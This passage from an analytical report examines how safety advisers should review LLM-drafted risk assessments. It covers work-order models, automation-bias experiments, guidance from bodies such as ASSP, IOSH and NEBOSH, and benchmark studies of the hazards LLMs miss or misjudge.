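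Siddique's multiplication by 0.3 is also open to question. It assumes that a reviewer with 30% of her effort left will find 30% as much, but people tend to notice the obvious hazards early in a search. The real loss could be smaller, unless the AI missed mostly obscure hazards. The model also measures only hazards found, so it doesn't count approving the dust mask as a failure.

### Four orders of work

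Siddique compares four ways of dividing the work between a person and an AI. The table shows the results of his formulas for a person who finds 85% of the hazards alone and an AI that finds 65%.

| Order of work | What happens with the tank | Hazards found |
|---|---|---|
| AI drafts, person reviews | The adviser reads the AI's assessment and corrects it | 68% (73% with three reviewers) |
| Both work independently | The adviser and the AI each list the hazards, and someone then combines the lists | 84% (88% with three advisers) |
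| AI does only auxiliary tasks | The adviser identifies the hazards, and the AI formats the document and looks up standards | 84% |
| Person works first, AI looks for gaps | The adviser lists the hazards, and the AI then suggests additions | 90% |

Siddique compares 68% for AI-first review with 88% for independent work, but the 88% assumes three analysts and the 68% only one reviewer. With equal numbers of people, independent work still leads by a large margin, about 15 or 16 percentage points instead of 20.

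The 84% for one adviser working independently is slightly below the 85% she finds alone, yet adding the AI's list to hers can't reduce the number of hazards found. The figures conflict because Siddique's formula for independent work subtracts 12% for hazards that people and the AI both overlook, while his 85% baseline has no matching deduction. His figures therefore probably understate how well independent work would do against a person working alone.

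For auxiliary tasks, the result depends on keeping paperwork separate from safety thinking. If the AI rewrites the adviser's note about rust as a general remark about the tank's condition, it is no longer just doing paperwork, and the crew may never learn that the air inside could kill them.

### What the result depends on

In Siddique's formula, AI-first review does as well as a person alone only if the AI finds a large enough share of the hazards. The first version of the paper puts this break-even share at 74%, but the formula gives about 84% with the paper's own values. At 74%, AI-first review would find only about 76% of the hazards. The mistake makes AI-first review look easier to justify than it is on his assumptions.

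The same formulas show that AI-first review would do better than person-first review if the AI found more than about 91% of the hazards. This is because Siddique assumes that a person who has already made a list accepts only 70% of the AI's additions, and that the AI searches less well after seeing her list. An employer therefore can't choose an order permanently on principle. It needs to know how many hazards the current tool finds in its kind of work.

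Siddique warns that managers who see drafts appear in minutes will tighten schedules, and may tighten them again because the documents look no worse. But his formula for the person-first order doesn't account for any loss from having less time. If managers cut the adviser's first pass by 40% and she therefore found 40% fewer hazards, the 90% would fall to about 67%, roughly the same as AI-first review.

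If the reviewer could find only half the hazards unaided, instead of 85%, the formulas give almost the same result for AI-first review (67% instead of 68%), but the result for the person-first order falls from 90% to 66%. On these assumptions, an expert adds little more than a novice when reviewing AI drafts, and an employer gains nothing by asking a novice to go first. The order determines how much a person's skill affects the document, but going first helps only if the person is skilled enough, so the third view depends on the first view's competent person more than its name suggests.

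### Human review as false reassurance

If reviewers add as little as Siddique supposes, requiring a review could do harm by making a poor tool look safe. Ben Green at the University of Michigan made this argument about government algorithms before LLMs became common. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on how people should oversee algorithms, such as the risk scores that judges see before deciding whether to release a defendant. Green concluded from the research that people can't reliably do what these policies expect of them. For instance, police in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct at three times the actual rate.

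Green argues that the policies then give officials and the public false confidence in a flawed tool, and move the blame for its errors from the people who chose it to the person who reviews its output. Austria's public employment service, for example, praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that informs decisions about help for job seekers. When people criticised it, the agency called it only a second opinion that staff had to review.

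The same thing could happen with the tank. A software company could advertise expert risk assessments in two minutes and state in its terms that a competent person must check all output. After an accident, people would ask why the adviser signed, though she didn't choose the software or decide that she should check fifty drafts a week. In Britain, the law limits how much responsibility can shift to her, because the employer keeps the duty to make a suitable and sufficient assessment.

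Green also points out a contradiction in a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling. The court let judges consider a risk score in sentencing, and upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. But if a score may only support decisions that a judge would have reached anyway, there is no reason to use it. To improve decisions, it has to influence them, and then its errors can too. A hazard list that an adviser makes before opening the AI's draft eases this problem, because the employer can see what she thought before the AI could influence her.

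Green's evidence concerns government algorithms that mostly make predictions, though he says much of his analysis applies outside government. He also cites an exception, a child welfare screening tool in Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the tool's errors. He proposes that, before using a tool, an agency justify it in writing, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and get public approval. An employer could adopt the first two steps. They would also apply to the person-first order, since an employer that has the person work first without checking the results might get the same false reassurance.

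### Experiments on judging before seeing the AI's advice

In an early test, *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) showed people online photographs of meals and asked them to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something similar but lower in carbohydrate. The analysis covered 199 participants. A simulated AI gave advice that was right 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it missed the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing something else.

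Some participants saw the advice at once. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think first: they had to ask for the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own choice and then see it. On the questions that the AI got wrong, people picked the right ingredient this often:

- 49% with no AI
- 8% with the AI's advice shown at once
- 27% with the three designs taken together

The three designs recovered less than half of the accuracy people lost by seeing the wrong advice. Choosing before seeing the advice did not differ significantly from waiting for it or asking for it, so it is hard to credit the order of work in particular. Across all the questions, including those the AI got right, people found the right ingredient 57% of the time with the three designs and 56% of the time when they saw the advice at once. The designs improved the full answer, meaning both the ingredient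 and its replacement, only among people who enjoy demanding thought.

The participants were members of the public doing a low-stakes task. Their results probably understate the benefit of working first in hazard identification, because each meal had only one right ingredient, so accepting the AI's choice meant giving up their own. An adviser who has written "low oxygen" can keep it and add the AI's twelve hazards to her list.

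*From Tool to Teammate* (2025), a more recent randomised trial, found no advantage in doctors diagnosing a case before seeing the AI's opinion. The trial used a version of GPT that the researchers had customised for collaboration. Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first outperformed those using conventional resources by 9.9%, and clinicians who saw it second did so by 6.8%. The 3.0% difference between the two groups wasn't statistically significant, so the trial doesn't establish that either order is better. It counts against the idea that AI-first work always makes professionals worse. However, the published averages cover overall performance and can hide poor results in the cases where the AI is wrong, which matter most for the tank.

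The experiment closest to reviewing a safety file is probably the one in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026). The researchers gave 393 people a set of documents that varied in relevance and trustworthiness, and asked them to write a reasoned decision on a civic question. Each participant had either 10 or 30 minutes and could use an LLM only in the first third of that time, only in the last third, throughout, or not at all.

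With 30 minutes, people who started alone wrote better essays than people who had the LLM from the start. They also remembered the documents better, which suggests that the others had taken in less of the material they were meant to judge. With 10 minutes, people who had the LLM from the start wrote better essays. Extra time greatly helped people who started alone but did little for the others.

Zhi and colleagues also asked participants to assess their own critical thinking, and the answers barely differed between the groups. An adviser who reads the AI's draft first may therefore not realise that doing so has made her analysis worse. The group that never got the LLM also did well when given 30 minutes, so the benefit seems to come from working alone first, not from anything the LLM added later. Zhi and colleagues cite two earlier experiments that found a similar benefit. Students learned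 more maths when they tried the problems before seeing an LLM's explanation, and writers had more original ideas when they used an LLM only in the second half of the task.

None of these experiments involved safety practitioners or a hazard list. Together, they give reasonable support for working first when the person has enough time, and suggest that it can backfire when time is short. They don't show that order matters more than skill, because none of them varied both.

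### The cost in time

The obvious objection is that employers use AI to save time, and an adviser saves much less time if she has to think through every job before opening the draft. If she checks fifty assessments a week, she can't do fifty careful analyses first. She might start listing three hazards to satisfy the rule and then open the draft, which would leave the employer with a record of independent judgement when she had exercised little.

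People who favour working first can reply that an employer doesn't have to require it for every task. Siddique recommends choosing an order for each activity rather than for a whole project. The AI could draft the stockroom assessment for an adviser to review, but she would start the tank assessment herself. She would only need to list the hazards in note form, and the AI could then look for gaps and help with the write-up.

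Much of the extra time for the tank may already be needed, because HSE expects someone to look at the workplace and talk to the workers, and the adviser can make her list while she does this. If the AI seemed to save hours because nobody went to the site, the employer skipped a necessary step.

A hazard list that the adviser writes before seeing the AI's output is also useful after the job is finished. The final hazard table can look the same whether an expert thought it through or somebody merely approved it. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), an experiment in which workers judged images with AI advice, recorded each worker's choice before showing the recommendation, to see what the AI had changed. An employer can make the same comparison by keeping the adviser's dated notes. If the AI often adds serious hazards that the adviser missed, she may need help with that kind of work. If it rarely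 adds anything useful, the employer can ask whether it is worth paying for.

If employers reserve the method for high-risk jobs, someone has to decide that a job is high-risk before anyone has identified its hazards. A work order that reads "clean tank 4" may look routine to a manager in an office. It would be safer to fix the high-risk categories in advance, such as any entry into a confined space, and to let any worker or adviser add a job to them. The adviser also needs protected time for her first pass. If there are only ten minutes before the crew goes in, the employer should delay the job, because ten minutes is too short to assess a tank that nobody has inspected, whichever order the work is done in.

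## What professional bodies have published and what they ask of members

Several professional bodies have published documents on AI since 2024, mostly guidance and strategies. The guidance is advisory, and the strategies describe what the bodies hope to do later. Codes of conduct are binding on members, but their rules concern competence in general.

### Rules that bind members

According to IOSH's *How we are run*, members must follow the rules in its Royal Charter of 2002. They also have a Code of Conduct, which includes a standard on competence. The trade publication SHP describes this as having the knowledge, skills and experience for one's role and knowing the limits of one's competence. The standard extends to a member's team, so a safety manager who asks a new graduate to review AI drafts for confined spaces must make sure the graduate can judge them.

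A member who knows nothing about confined spaces and signs the tank assessment because the draft looks professional would clearly fall short of this standard. Like the legal tests of competence, the standard is less useful against experts who rely too heavily on AI output.

Codes also change slowly. The Australian Institute of Occupational Hygienists (AIOH), whose members deal with exposure to hazards such as dust and fumes, replaced its May 2020 code on August 1, 2026, and set the next review for July 2030 (AIOH, 2026). A code on that timetable can require members to know their limits, but it can't be updated fast enough to cover the faults of particular AI tools, so guidance and training have to cover them.

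### Experience as the safeguard in American advice

The board of the American Society of Safety Professionals (ASSP), which has more than 35,000 members worldwide, approved a position on AI on September 30, 2024. ASSP's *The Role of AI in the Future of Work and Safety* sets out that position as four principles: trust, transparency, equity and privacy. The trust principle, which matters most to a reviewer, is that AI should enhance professionals' skills without replacing their judgement, and that professionals should oversee AI-driven safety work so that decisions take account of context, ethics and exposures.

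ASSP presents these as its beliefs and doesn't set a standard for oversight. A member could claim to have overseen the tank draft after spending an hour on it or after only glancing at it.

ASSP's members reported more specific needs. Many said they lacked knowledge of AI. They wanted intermediate-level training, guidance on verifying information and help with asking AI better questions. They were also concerned about how AI might affect their professional obligations and certifications. So practitioners were asking for some of the skills they need according to the second view.

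On February 19, 2026, the AI task force of the American Society of Safety Professionals (ASSP) released a white paper, *AI and the Evolving Role of EHS Professionals* (EHS stands for environmental, health and safety). According to ASSP (2026), most members are still exploring AI, while those who use it report large time savings on safety reports, policies and training materials. ASSP's summary of the paper also calls experience "critical to validating AI outputs".

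One of the examples comes from Chet Brandon, a task force member who has worked in the field for 35 years and leads safety at a chemical adhesives company. Brandon (2026), in *How to Use AI to Preserve and Expand EHS Knowledge*, describes a possible overpressure problem in a chemical reactor. He asked an AI tool to summarise the industry standards for rupture disks, which burst to release pressure. The answer was detailed and looked professional, but he spotted the abbreviation PRV, for pressure relief valve. The AI had confused rupture disks with these valves, which open under pressure and can close again.

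Brandon's experience clearly helped him here. But people can only describe the errors they caught, so the example doesn't show how many errors experienced practitioners miss. This was also a commission error that left a clue in the text. If the tool had omitted a requirement for rupture disks, he would have had no odd abbreviation to notice.

Brandon doesn't assume that the next generation will have the same experience. He worries about "knowledge atrophy" because newer professionals get instant answers without the context, and he wants mentors to teach them to question and validate AI output. He has also built a "digital twin" of himself for his team, an AI model based on more than 300 pages of his presentations, notes and published work. It may well preserve useful lessons, but a newcomer who asks it about rupture disks still has to judge the answer, a skill Brandon learned partly in a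 steel mill.

Risk & Insurance's *EHS Professionals Share How They Are Using AI to Make Workplaces Safer* (2026) reports more of the white paper's advice. Rick Barker of the software company VelocityEHS suggests that beginners practise different prompts on existing safety plans. This is sensible because someone who knows a plan well has a fair chance of noticing the AI's mistakes.

Arianna Howard, a consultant on the task force, cites a "10-hour rule" from Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, that people need about ten hours of hands-on use to understand what AI could do for them. Howard adds that by then they are "bought in". Those hours may help overcome reluctance, but enthusiasm for AI doesn't necessarily make a reviewer better at finding its mistakes. For the tank, ten hours looking for faults in AI drafts would probably be better preparation.

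Some of the people giving this advice have a commercial interest in AI. Besides Barker, the task force includes Natasha Porter, who wrote *Aligning AI Use with Organizational Priorities* (Porter, 2026) as chief customer officer of Benchmark Gensuite, another safety software company. ASSP also sells an AI tool, according to *ASSP Launches Safety Trekr AI*. Their advice may still be good, but they have more reason to encourage members to start using AI than to emphasize how often reviewers miss its errors.

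ASSP's AI strategy is only an announcement so far. In *ASSP's AI Strategy*, Johnson (2026), who chairs the task force, lists five pillars: strategic leadership, AI competency development, research, trusted authority and ethical leadership. When she wrote in late February, the board still had to review the recommendations, and staff had to assess feasibility and draft an implementation plan. Competency development means equipping professionals with the "skills, knowledge and experience to lead in AI-driven EHS", but Johnson doesn't break this down into anything an employer could test.

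Johnson describes using AI while she was a safety director in telecommunications. It helped her produce training modules of two to five minutes, which experts then reviewed for accuracy, and the work took hours instead of days. Siddique criticises this order, in which AI goes first and experts review afterwards. It may be fine for a short talk on ladders, but Johnson doesn't report how many errors the experts found or missed.

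### IOSH's competency framework and the question of AI

IOSH's competency framework, launched in 2019, describes what a safety professional should be able to do. It has 69 competencies in 12 areas. The technical areas include health and safety law and risk management, the core areas include strategy and planning, and the behavioural areas include communication and personal performance.

IOSH tells members to adapt the framework to their role, level and sector. They rate themselves with an online tool, compare the results with the competencies for their membership grade and draw up a development plan. Self-rating is a reasonable way for members to find subjects they have not studied, such as environmental law, but a poor way to find out that they overlook hazards in AI drafts. The experiment by Zhi and colleagues suggested that people may not notice when AI has made their analysis worse.

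In February 2025, IOSH invited members, employers, recruiters and business leaders to review the framework. They judged it comprehensive and effective. IOSH promised more support and guidance on using it, but its account of the review doesn't mention a new competency for AI.

In the July/August 2025 issue of IOSH Magazine, Duncan Spencer, IOSH's head of advice and practice, wrote that the review had pointed to the growing importance of digital literacy and data analysis, and to a need for better critical thinking. Spencer recommended "a healthy suspicion" of information that AI chat tools gather from the internet. He also asked how practitioners can verify the accuracy, validity and truth of their sources. That is the right question for someone compiling a legal register, but he didn't answer it in the editorial.

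IOSH went a little further in its white paper *The digital dilemma* (2026), which it was promoting by March 2026. The paper recommends that safety professionals do continuing professional development (CPD) that covers the risks of new technology, digital literacy and data analysis. It also recommends that employers use "human-in-command" approaches, in which people keep the power to decide. Most of the paper deals with technology's effects on workers, such as surveillance, fatigue and management by algorithm, so an adviser would learn more from it about assessing a scheduling system than about checking an AI-written assessment of a tank.

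Boocock (2026), in *IOSH demands action as tech outpaces worker protection*, states that 59% of organisations introduce new tools without any safety training. In the white paper, 41% of businesses reported providing safety training when they introduced tangible technology, such as drones and wearable devices, and the 59% is the remainder. It doesn't measure how many employers train people to review LLM output.

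CPD is also a loose requirement, since reading the institution's magazine can count towards it. IOSH Magazine's *IOSH September October 2025* (2025) includes a feature on whether AI is useful for generating risk assessments or just a chance to cut corners. Reading it could make a reviewer more careful, but doesn't show that she is. A practitioner writing in HSM's *Practitioner viewpoint* complains that CPD in the profession favours knowledge and technical capability and gives limited support for critical appraisal, which is the skill a reviewer needs most.

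IOSH made a similar point at the International Labour Conference in Geneva on June 3, 2026. *AI must be people-first to make work safer, IOSH warns* (Boocock, 2026) reports that IOSH's head of policy, Ruth Wilkinson, said workers, managers and safety professionals need the knowledge and skills to understand and manage AI-related risks. She mainly asked for safeguards on workplace AI, including an assessment of its effects on health, safety and fundamental rights before anyone deploys it. She did not specify which skills people need or place any new duty on IOSH members.

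In September 2026, IOSH published a guide for practitioners. In *Deep dive* (2026), IOSH promises examples of AI in safety practice, advice on governance, and "the skills and ethics you need for the AI era". According to a summary in myosh's *IOSH evaluates benefits and emerging risks of artificial intelligence in workplace safety*, IOSH names automation bias and over-reliance among the risks, and considers human judgement and professional accountability still necessary. IOSH had not named either risk in its description of the 69 competencies.

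### Training guidance for occupational health staff

The most detailed advice comes from the neighbouring field of occupational health, whose doctors, nurses and other staff advise on how work affects people's health. For the tank, they might assess whether a worker is fit to go in wearing breathing apparatus. In January 2026, the Society of Occupational Medicine published guidance that it had produced with iOH, the Association of Occupational Health and Wellbeing Professionals. Healey, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use Guidance for UK Occupational Health*, devote a section to training and competency, which asks organisations and their staff to:

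- give all staff training in the effective and ethical use of AI, and document both the training and their competency
- identify the level of skill that each group of users needs
- develop a core set of AI competencies for everyone, with additions for particular groups
- offer specialised training for AI in occupational health
- consider building a library of prompts
- follow their professional codes and report concerns about AI competence to a manager
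- work within their competence and "not rely on AI to supplement it"

The last item states the first view more clearly than anything else in these documents. It would rule out the office safety adviser using an LLM to take on her first confined space. Most of the other items support the second view, because they treat competence with AI as something to teach and record separately. But Healey and colleagues leave each organisation to write its own core competencies, so these could be as vague as "AI literacy" is in the EU AI Act.

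The section on human oversight advises that appropriately qualified staff should review all AI-generated content before anyone uses it, check it for inaccuracies and compare it with source documents. Clinicians must also have the time and resources to do this.

Checking AI output against its source works well for much of occupational health. If an AI summarises a worker's medical record and leaves out his asthma, the reviewer can find the omission by reading the record. A hazard list for the tank has no such source, so an employer who uses this guidance for safety work would need to add a site visit.

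The first of the guidance's two appendices helps users decide whether an AI product counts as a medical device and what they must do if it does. Its entries on accuracy include "Train staff to identify and correct errors." This is the closest Healey and colleagues come to covering training in how to find errors, but they don't describe any exercises, set a pass mark or say how often staff should repeat the training.

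The second appendix is a risk assessment checklist for AI tools, with eight categories:

- data ethics, security and privacy
- fairness and representativeness
- robustness and reliability
- ethical considerations
- legal and regulatory compliance
- testing and validation
- governance and documentation
- sustainability and environmental impact

For each item, the user scores the severity and the likelihood of the possible harm, each from 1 to 3, and multiplies the two scores. Suppose an occupational health service is assessing a tool that summarises health records. Wrong health advice could cause serious harm, so the severity is 3. If the tool has some weaknesses but good controls, the likelihood might be 2, which gives a score of 6 out of 9. The user can also add comments and supporting evidence, such as a statement from the supplier.

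The checklist could stop an organisation from buying a poor tool, but it assesses the tool, not the people who check its output. An organisation can meet one item, "meaningful human oversight", by providing mechanisms that let people make decisions. An approval button could be enough, even if the person pressing it misses half the errors. To find out how well that person catches errors, the organisation would also have to score their performance.

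The document tells readers to check for inaccuracies, but it also contains two. Neither is dangerous, and both would suit a checking exercise. The chart for calculating risk scores gives 1 × 1 as 3. The glossary describes DeepSeek as a search engine, when it is a Chinese company that develops LLMs, and the name of its chatbot.

Healey and colleagues state that the guidance isn't a substitute for legal, clinical or technical advice, and the bodies behind it accept no liability for the results. The guidance is not binding, but some of the laws and professional codes it mentions are themselves binding.

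### What a NEBOSH Verified course teaches

NEBOSH is a British awarding body for health and safety qualifications. Employers often look for its certificates when hiring, so a course with its name attached can seem like proof of competence. In January 2026 it launched NEBOSH Verified, a service that reviews the quality and impact of training providers' own courses. NEBOSH (2026) says that it verifies only a select number at a time. Phoenix Health and Safety was the first UK organisation to have a course verified, and the course is about AI.

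Verification means that NEBOSH has reviewed the course, not that it has examined each person who finishes it. By contrast, NEBOSH explains that to earn one of its qualifications, a learner has to study with an accredited provider and then take an assessment.

Phoenix Health and Safety's *Artificial Intelligence* recommends 18 hours for the online course, including the final assessment. The 24 learning outcomes include distinguishing types of AI, explaining predictive analytics, assessing cameras and wearable sensors, designing dashboards, calculating return on investment, evaluating suppliers and recognising regulatory requirements. Learners should also be able to evaluate AI's benefits and limitations, including common misconceptions.

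Phoenix's course might be useful to a manager who is choosing a safety system. Its listed learning outcomes don't include checking an AI-drafted risk assessment or legal register, tracing a citation or finding an omitted hazard, though the course may touch on these when it covers limitations.

The assessment is a multiple-choice quiz, which learners who fail can retake immediately at no extra cost. A quiz can check whether someone knows what automation bias is, but it supplies a question and possible answers, whereas the tank reviewer has to notice without prompting that something is missing from a finished document. Immediate retakes also make a pass weaker evidence, because learners can try again while they still remember the questions.

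Safety, Health & Wellbeing Live (2026) notes that learners receive a downloadable certificate. In its marketing, Phoenix Health and Safety claims the course equips professionals with "defensible, real-world competence". The published outcomes and the quiz don't support that claim for people who review AI drafts. An employer could accept the certificate as evidence of general AI literacy and still test the reviewer on a faulty tank assessment.

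NEBOSH has a separate service, NEBOSH Endorsed, for training that employers run internally. It offers to help employers measure outcomes, and says it endorses training only where it expects real improvements in health and safety performance. An employer with its own exercises for reviewers could apply, and would then have to think about what improvement to measure.

In NEBOSH's *AI* (2025), David Towlson, the organisation's director of learning and assessment, warns that AI can miss things and that people can easily rely on it too much and accept all its output as true. He wants practitioners to analyse the output critically and check it, because they remain accountable for it.

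The same article describes Lucian D'Arco, a safety manager in Norway who oversees 700 workers. He has an AI assistant review risk assessments and method statements written by people, rather than the other way round. He has loaded about 150 earlier sets for it to draw on, and it gives him seven areas to focus on. He used to spend hours reading these documents.

D'Arco checks the AI's result, and if it fails to review hot work properly (welding and other work that can start a fire), he feeds that part back in and has it try again. He can do this because he knows hot work was in the documents. But if the AI misses a problem he doesn't know about, his seven areas may direct him to other pages. So a reviewer can make omission errors even when a person wrote the original, if she uses an AI to select which parts to read closely. The article doesn't report how often his assistant misses something.

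### What the bodies ask for and what they test

The table compares the main documents, with the view that each comes closest to.

| Document | Date and status | Competence named | Assessment required | On over-reliance | Closest view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASSP, position statement | September 2024, advice | Overseeing AI-driven safety work | None | AI should not replace human judgement | Existing competence |
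| ASSP, white paper | February 2026, advice | Experience to validate output | None in ASSP's summary | AI does not replace professional judgement | Existing competence |
| Johnson, on ASSP's strategy | February 2026, announced | Skills, knowledge and experience to lead in AI | None so far | AI should enhance judgement, not replace it | AI-specific competence |
| IOSH, competency framework | 2019, reviewed in 2025; professional standard | 69 competencies, with no mention of AI in IOSH's summary | Self-assessment | Not mentioned in the summary | Existing competence |
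| IOSH, *The digital dilemma* | 2026, advice | Digital literacy and data analysis | None, but calls for CPD | People should stay in command | AI-specific competence |
| Boocock, on IOSH's Geneva speech | June 2026, policy statement | Managing AI-related risks | None | Calls for responsible governance | AI-specific competence |
| IOSH, *Deep dive* | September 2026, advice | Skills and ethics for AI | None listed | Names it as a risk | AI-specific competence |
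| Healey and colleagues | January 2026, advice | Core AI competencies, which employers define | Record of training and competency, but no set test | Staff must not use AI to make up for missing competence | AI-specific competence, on top of existing competence |
| NEBOSH, article on AI | October 2025, advice | Critical analysis | None | Warns that it happens easily | Existing competence |
| Phoenix Health and Safety, verified course | January 2026, voluntary | General knowledge of AI in safety | Multiple-choice quiz | Covers AI's limitations | AI-specific competence |

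The New Zealand Institute of Safety Management, where Birnie works, also plans to produce ethical guidelines on AI. Such guidelines could tell members to be open about their use of AI and to turn down work they can't judge.

The idea that the order of work matters has had much less influence. Neither ASSP's position statement nor the guidance by Healey and colleagues recommends that practitioners write their own hazard list before reading the AI's, and Phoenix's learning outcomes don't include this step. Reviewers who follow the guidance by Healey and colleagues would still see the AI's draft first.

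ASSP, IOSH, the Society of Occupational Medicine and NEBOSH all expect people to keep exercising judgement over AI, but none describes a seeded-error test of whether they can find its faults. ASSP already has good material for one in Brandon's rupture disk answer. It could give the answer to a few hundred members, without telling them what was wrong, and count how many notice the valve error.

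## Which errors appear in AI-generated hazard lists and risk assessments

The three views rest on different assumptions about the errors reviewers face. If AI drafts mostly contain mistakes that any safety adviser would recognise, existing competence should be largely sufficient. If many of the mistakes are peculiar to LLMs, reviewers have to learn about them. If the worst mistakes are omissions, spotting them depends heavily on whether the reviewer thought about the job before reading the draft.

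Researchers have tested LLMs on hazard lists and risk ratings in several fields, though more often in engineering than in everyday workplace safety. The errors they report fall into five types: missing hazards, wrong context, wrong ratings, weak or generic controls, and invented facts. Errors about the law also appear in risk assessments, but they do the most damage in legal registers.

### Drafts that resemble an expert's

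In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a standard method in the chemical industry, a team goes through a drawing of the plant and asks what would happen if, for example, the flow in a pipe stopped or the pressure rose. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemini the same drawing and a standard prompt. Each model had to write the whole HAZOP worksheet without human help, and the researchers compared the results with an expert's worksheet.

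All four models scored above 86% for similarity to the expert's text, but only 19% to 37% of the accident scenarios they wrote were valid. Gemini wrote the most scenarios, about 34 per worksheet. Even if 37% of these were valid, a reviewer would have to find and reject about 21. A reviewer who judged the worksheet by how much it resembled good ones she had seen would probably approve it.

Siddique quotes the same range but credits it to the wrong paper. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, studied a different method, which looks for ways that a control system can contribute to an accident. They used ChatGPT to analyse automatic emergency braking in cars and a system for managing electricity demand. ChatGPT tended to give more conservative and less comprehensive results, and it wasn't reliable enough without human intervention. However,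 they concluded that it might outperform human experts if people designed the collaboration carefully.

The way a user prompts the AI also affects the reviewer's work. Fraunhofer IKS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification* warns that a single request to list hazards produces inconsistently structured output that is hard to trace back to the inputs. If a list contains 34 scenarios and doesn't show which valve or pipe each one comes from, the reviewer has to work that out before she can judge any of them.

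### Missing hazards

In *Improving Construction Site Safety with Large Language Models*, La Fata, Barone and Cammarata (2026) asked GPT-4o to score the danger in 102 photographs of building work on a scale from 0 to 1. Half the photographs came from Google and half from building sites in Sicily. Four experts, each with 30 years in health and safety, rated the same photographs independently. The researchers took a score of 0.4 or more to mean that somebody should intervene.

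By the experts' average, 92 of the scenes needed intervention, and GPT-4o missed 28 of them (30%). The experts agreed with 64 of the 68 warnings it gave. But of the 34 scenes it passed, they considered 28 dangerous, so a pass was very weak evidence that a scene was safe. The proportion of passed scenes that are dangerous would be lower on a typical site, because nearly all the photographs in this test showed something hazardous.

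La Fata and colleagues asked only how dangerous each scene was. In *Toward Trustworthy Construction Safety Hazard Detection with Visual-Language Models*, Orooje, Re Cecconi and colleagues (2026) asked models to name the hazards in 260 construction photographs. People had already labelled 421 hazards in these photographs. When given a plain request, GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023 that can read images, found 66% of the labelled hazards.

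Results are similar in laboratories. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Safety Risks in Scientific Labs* tests models on 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 realistic laboratory scenarios. According to Gaulin, in *New AI Safety Benchmarking Reveals Major Risks in Experimental Decision-Making*, no model scored above 70% on identifying hazards, and several scored below 50% on improper equipment use.

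Siddique's assumption that an AI finds 65% of the hazards therefore looks reasonable for a general model given a simple request. Purpose-built systems do better. Orooje and colleagues built one that found 90% of the hazards in the photographs. *Proactive safety reasoning in human-robot collaboration in disassembly* reports a hazard recall of 92 for GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, for the task of dismantling electric car batteries with a robot. The researchers had connected the model to reference documents and a structured database of related facts.

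By Siddique's formulas, AI-first review does better than person-first review once the AI finds about 91% of the hazards. An employer with a specialised tool for a narrow, repetitive task might therefore gain little from making the adviser go first. Another system found 90% of the hazards visible in photographs, but that doesn't mean ChatGPT will find 90% of the hazards in a tank.

An LLM may also consider hazards one at a time and miss their combined effect. *Large language models powered system safety assessment* (2025) reports that ChatGPT and Gemini, when they worked alone, failed to apply systems thinking or follow up on their own earlier output.

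*Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment* (Iqbal, 2026) tested whether language models recognise hazards that arise from a combination of sensor readings. It gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek, Kimi and Llama 3.1 8B readings from 60 invented situations. In 20 of these, several readings were high but each was below its limit. For example, carbon monoxide was at 56 parts per million against a limit of 70, while carbon dioxide, fine dust and organic vapour were also at about 80% of their limits. The models generally listed each reading as within range and concluded that the place was safe.

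For substances that harm the body in similar ways, occupational hygienists divide each concentration by its limit and add the results. A total above 1 is cause for concern. If the air in the tank contained two such solvents, each at 60% of its limit, the total would be 1.2, although neither reading would set off an alarm.

Iqbal claims in his abstract that the models gave no precautionary warning, but "rarely" would be more accurate. DeepSeek scored 0.592 out of 1 for its recommended actions in these situations, so it must have recommended some precautions. The test also applies the addition rule to a mixture of carbon monoxide and dust, which the rule doesn't suit because they harm people in different ways. Iqbal labels 70 ppm of carbon monoxide as the level that the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health considers immediately dangerous to life or health, but that level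 is 1,200 ppm. He is the only author and recommends that an industrial hygienist check the answers in future work. His results are a good reason for reviewers to check combined exposures, but they don't provide a dependable error rate.

### Wrong context

In the University of Cambridge example, ChatGPT made a simple context error when it assumed that an experiment with hydrochloric acid would take place in a school. Every precaution in the assessment might have been right for a school, so a reviewer could have checked it line by line and found nothing wrong unless they compared it with the actual laboratory. Jessica Fitzgibbon, the department's safety manager, commented that AI isn't specific and "a risk assessment has to be". She added that her colleagues do work nobody has done before, so a model can't have learned about it.

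More context in the request would have prevented that error, but models also lose context they receive. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on risk assessment for cars. The benchmark contains 3,000 cases from real engineering projects, 1,000 of them reserved for testing. In every case the fault is the same, with the car producing drive force the driver didn't ask for, but the road, weather, speeds and nearby traffic vary.

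For each case, the models described what could happen and who might be hurt, and another LLM compared their answers with those of certified safety engineers. The researchers checked a sample of this LLM's marks against engineers' marks and found good agreement. When the prompt included three worked examples, every model scored above 0.95 out of 1 for naming the people at risk. No model scored above 0.20 for the chain of events that led to the accident and how well it fitted the situation. The hazard descriptions are plausible, as Wu and colleagues say, but the models scored very low on the part of the answer that depends most on the circumstances.

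In one of their examples, the engineers described a car that accelerates on a downhill road and hits a vehicle 33 metres ahead. The model left out the slope and the distance, and described the road as straight. The published summary of the case gives the distance but doesn't mention a slope, so the model may never have received that fact. A draft for the tank could fill a gap as the model did with the straight road, using a detail that is true of most tanks.

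Giving the model more local records helps, but it can still miss hazards. *HARNESS* (Das, Wiggins and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States that uses GPT-4o to look for hazards in work plans. The tool can search 65,107 reports of incidents, injuries and lessons learned at government energy sites. The researchers had GPT-4 mark 20 of the tool's own reports, which scored 5 out of 5 for accuracy but only 3 for completeness and 3 for specificity, because they left out some risks particular to the facility. The perfect score for accuracy is weak evidence, because no safety expert marked the reports and GPT-4 could compare them only with the work plans, not with the site.

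### Wrong ratings

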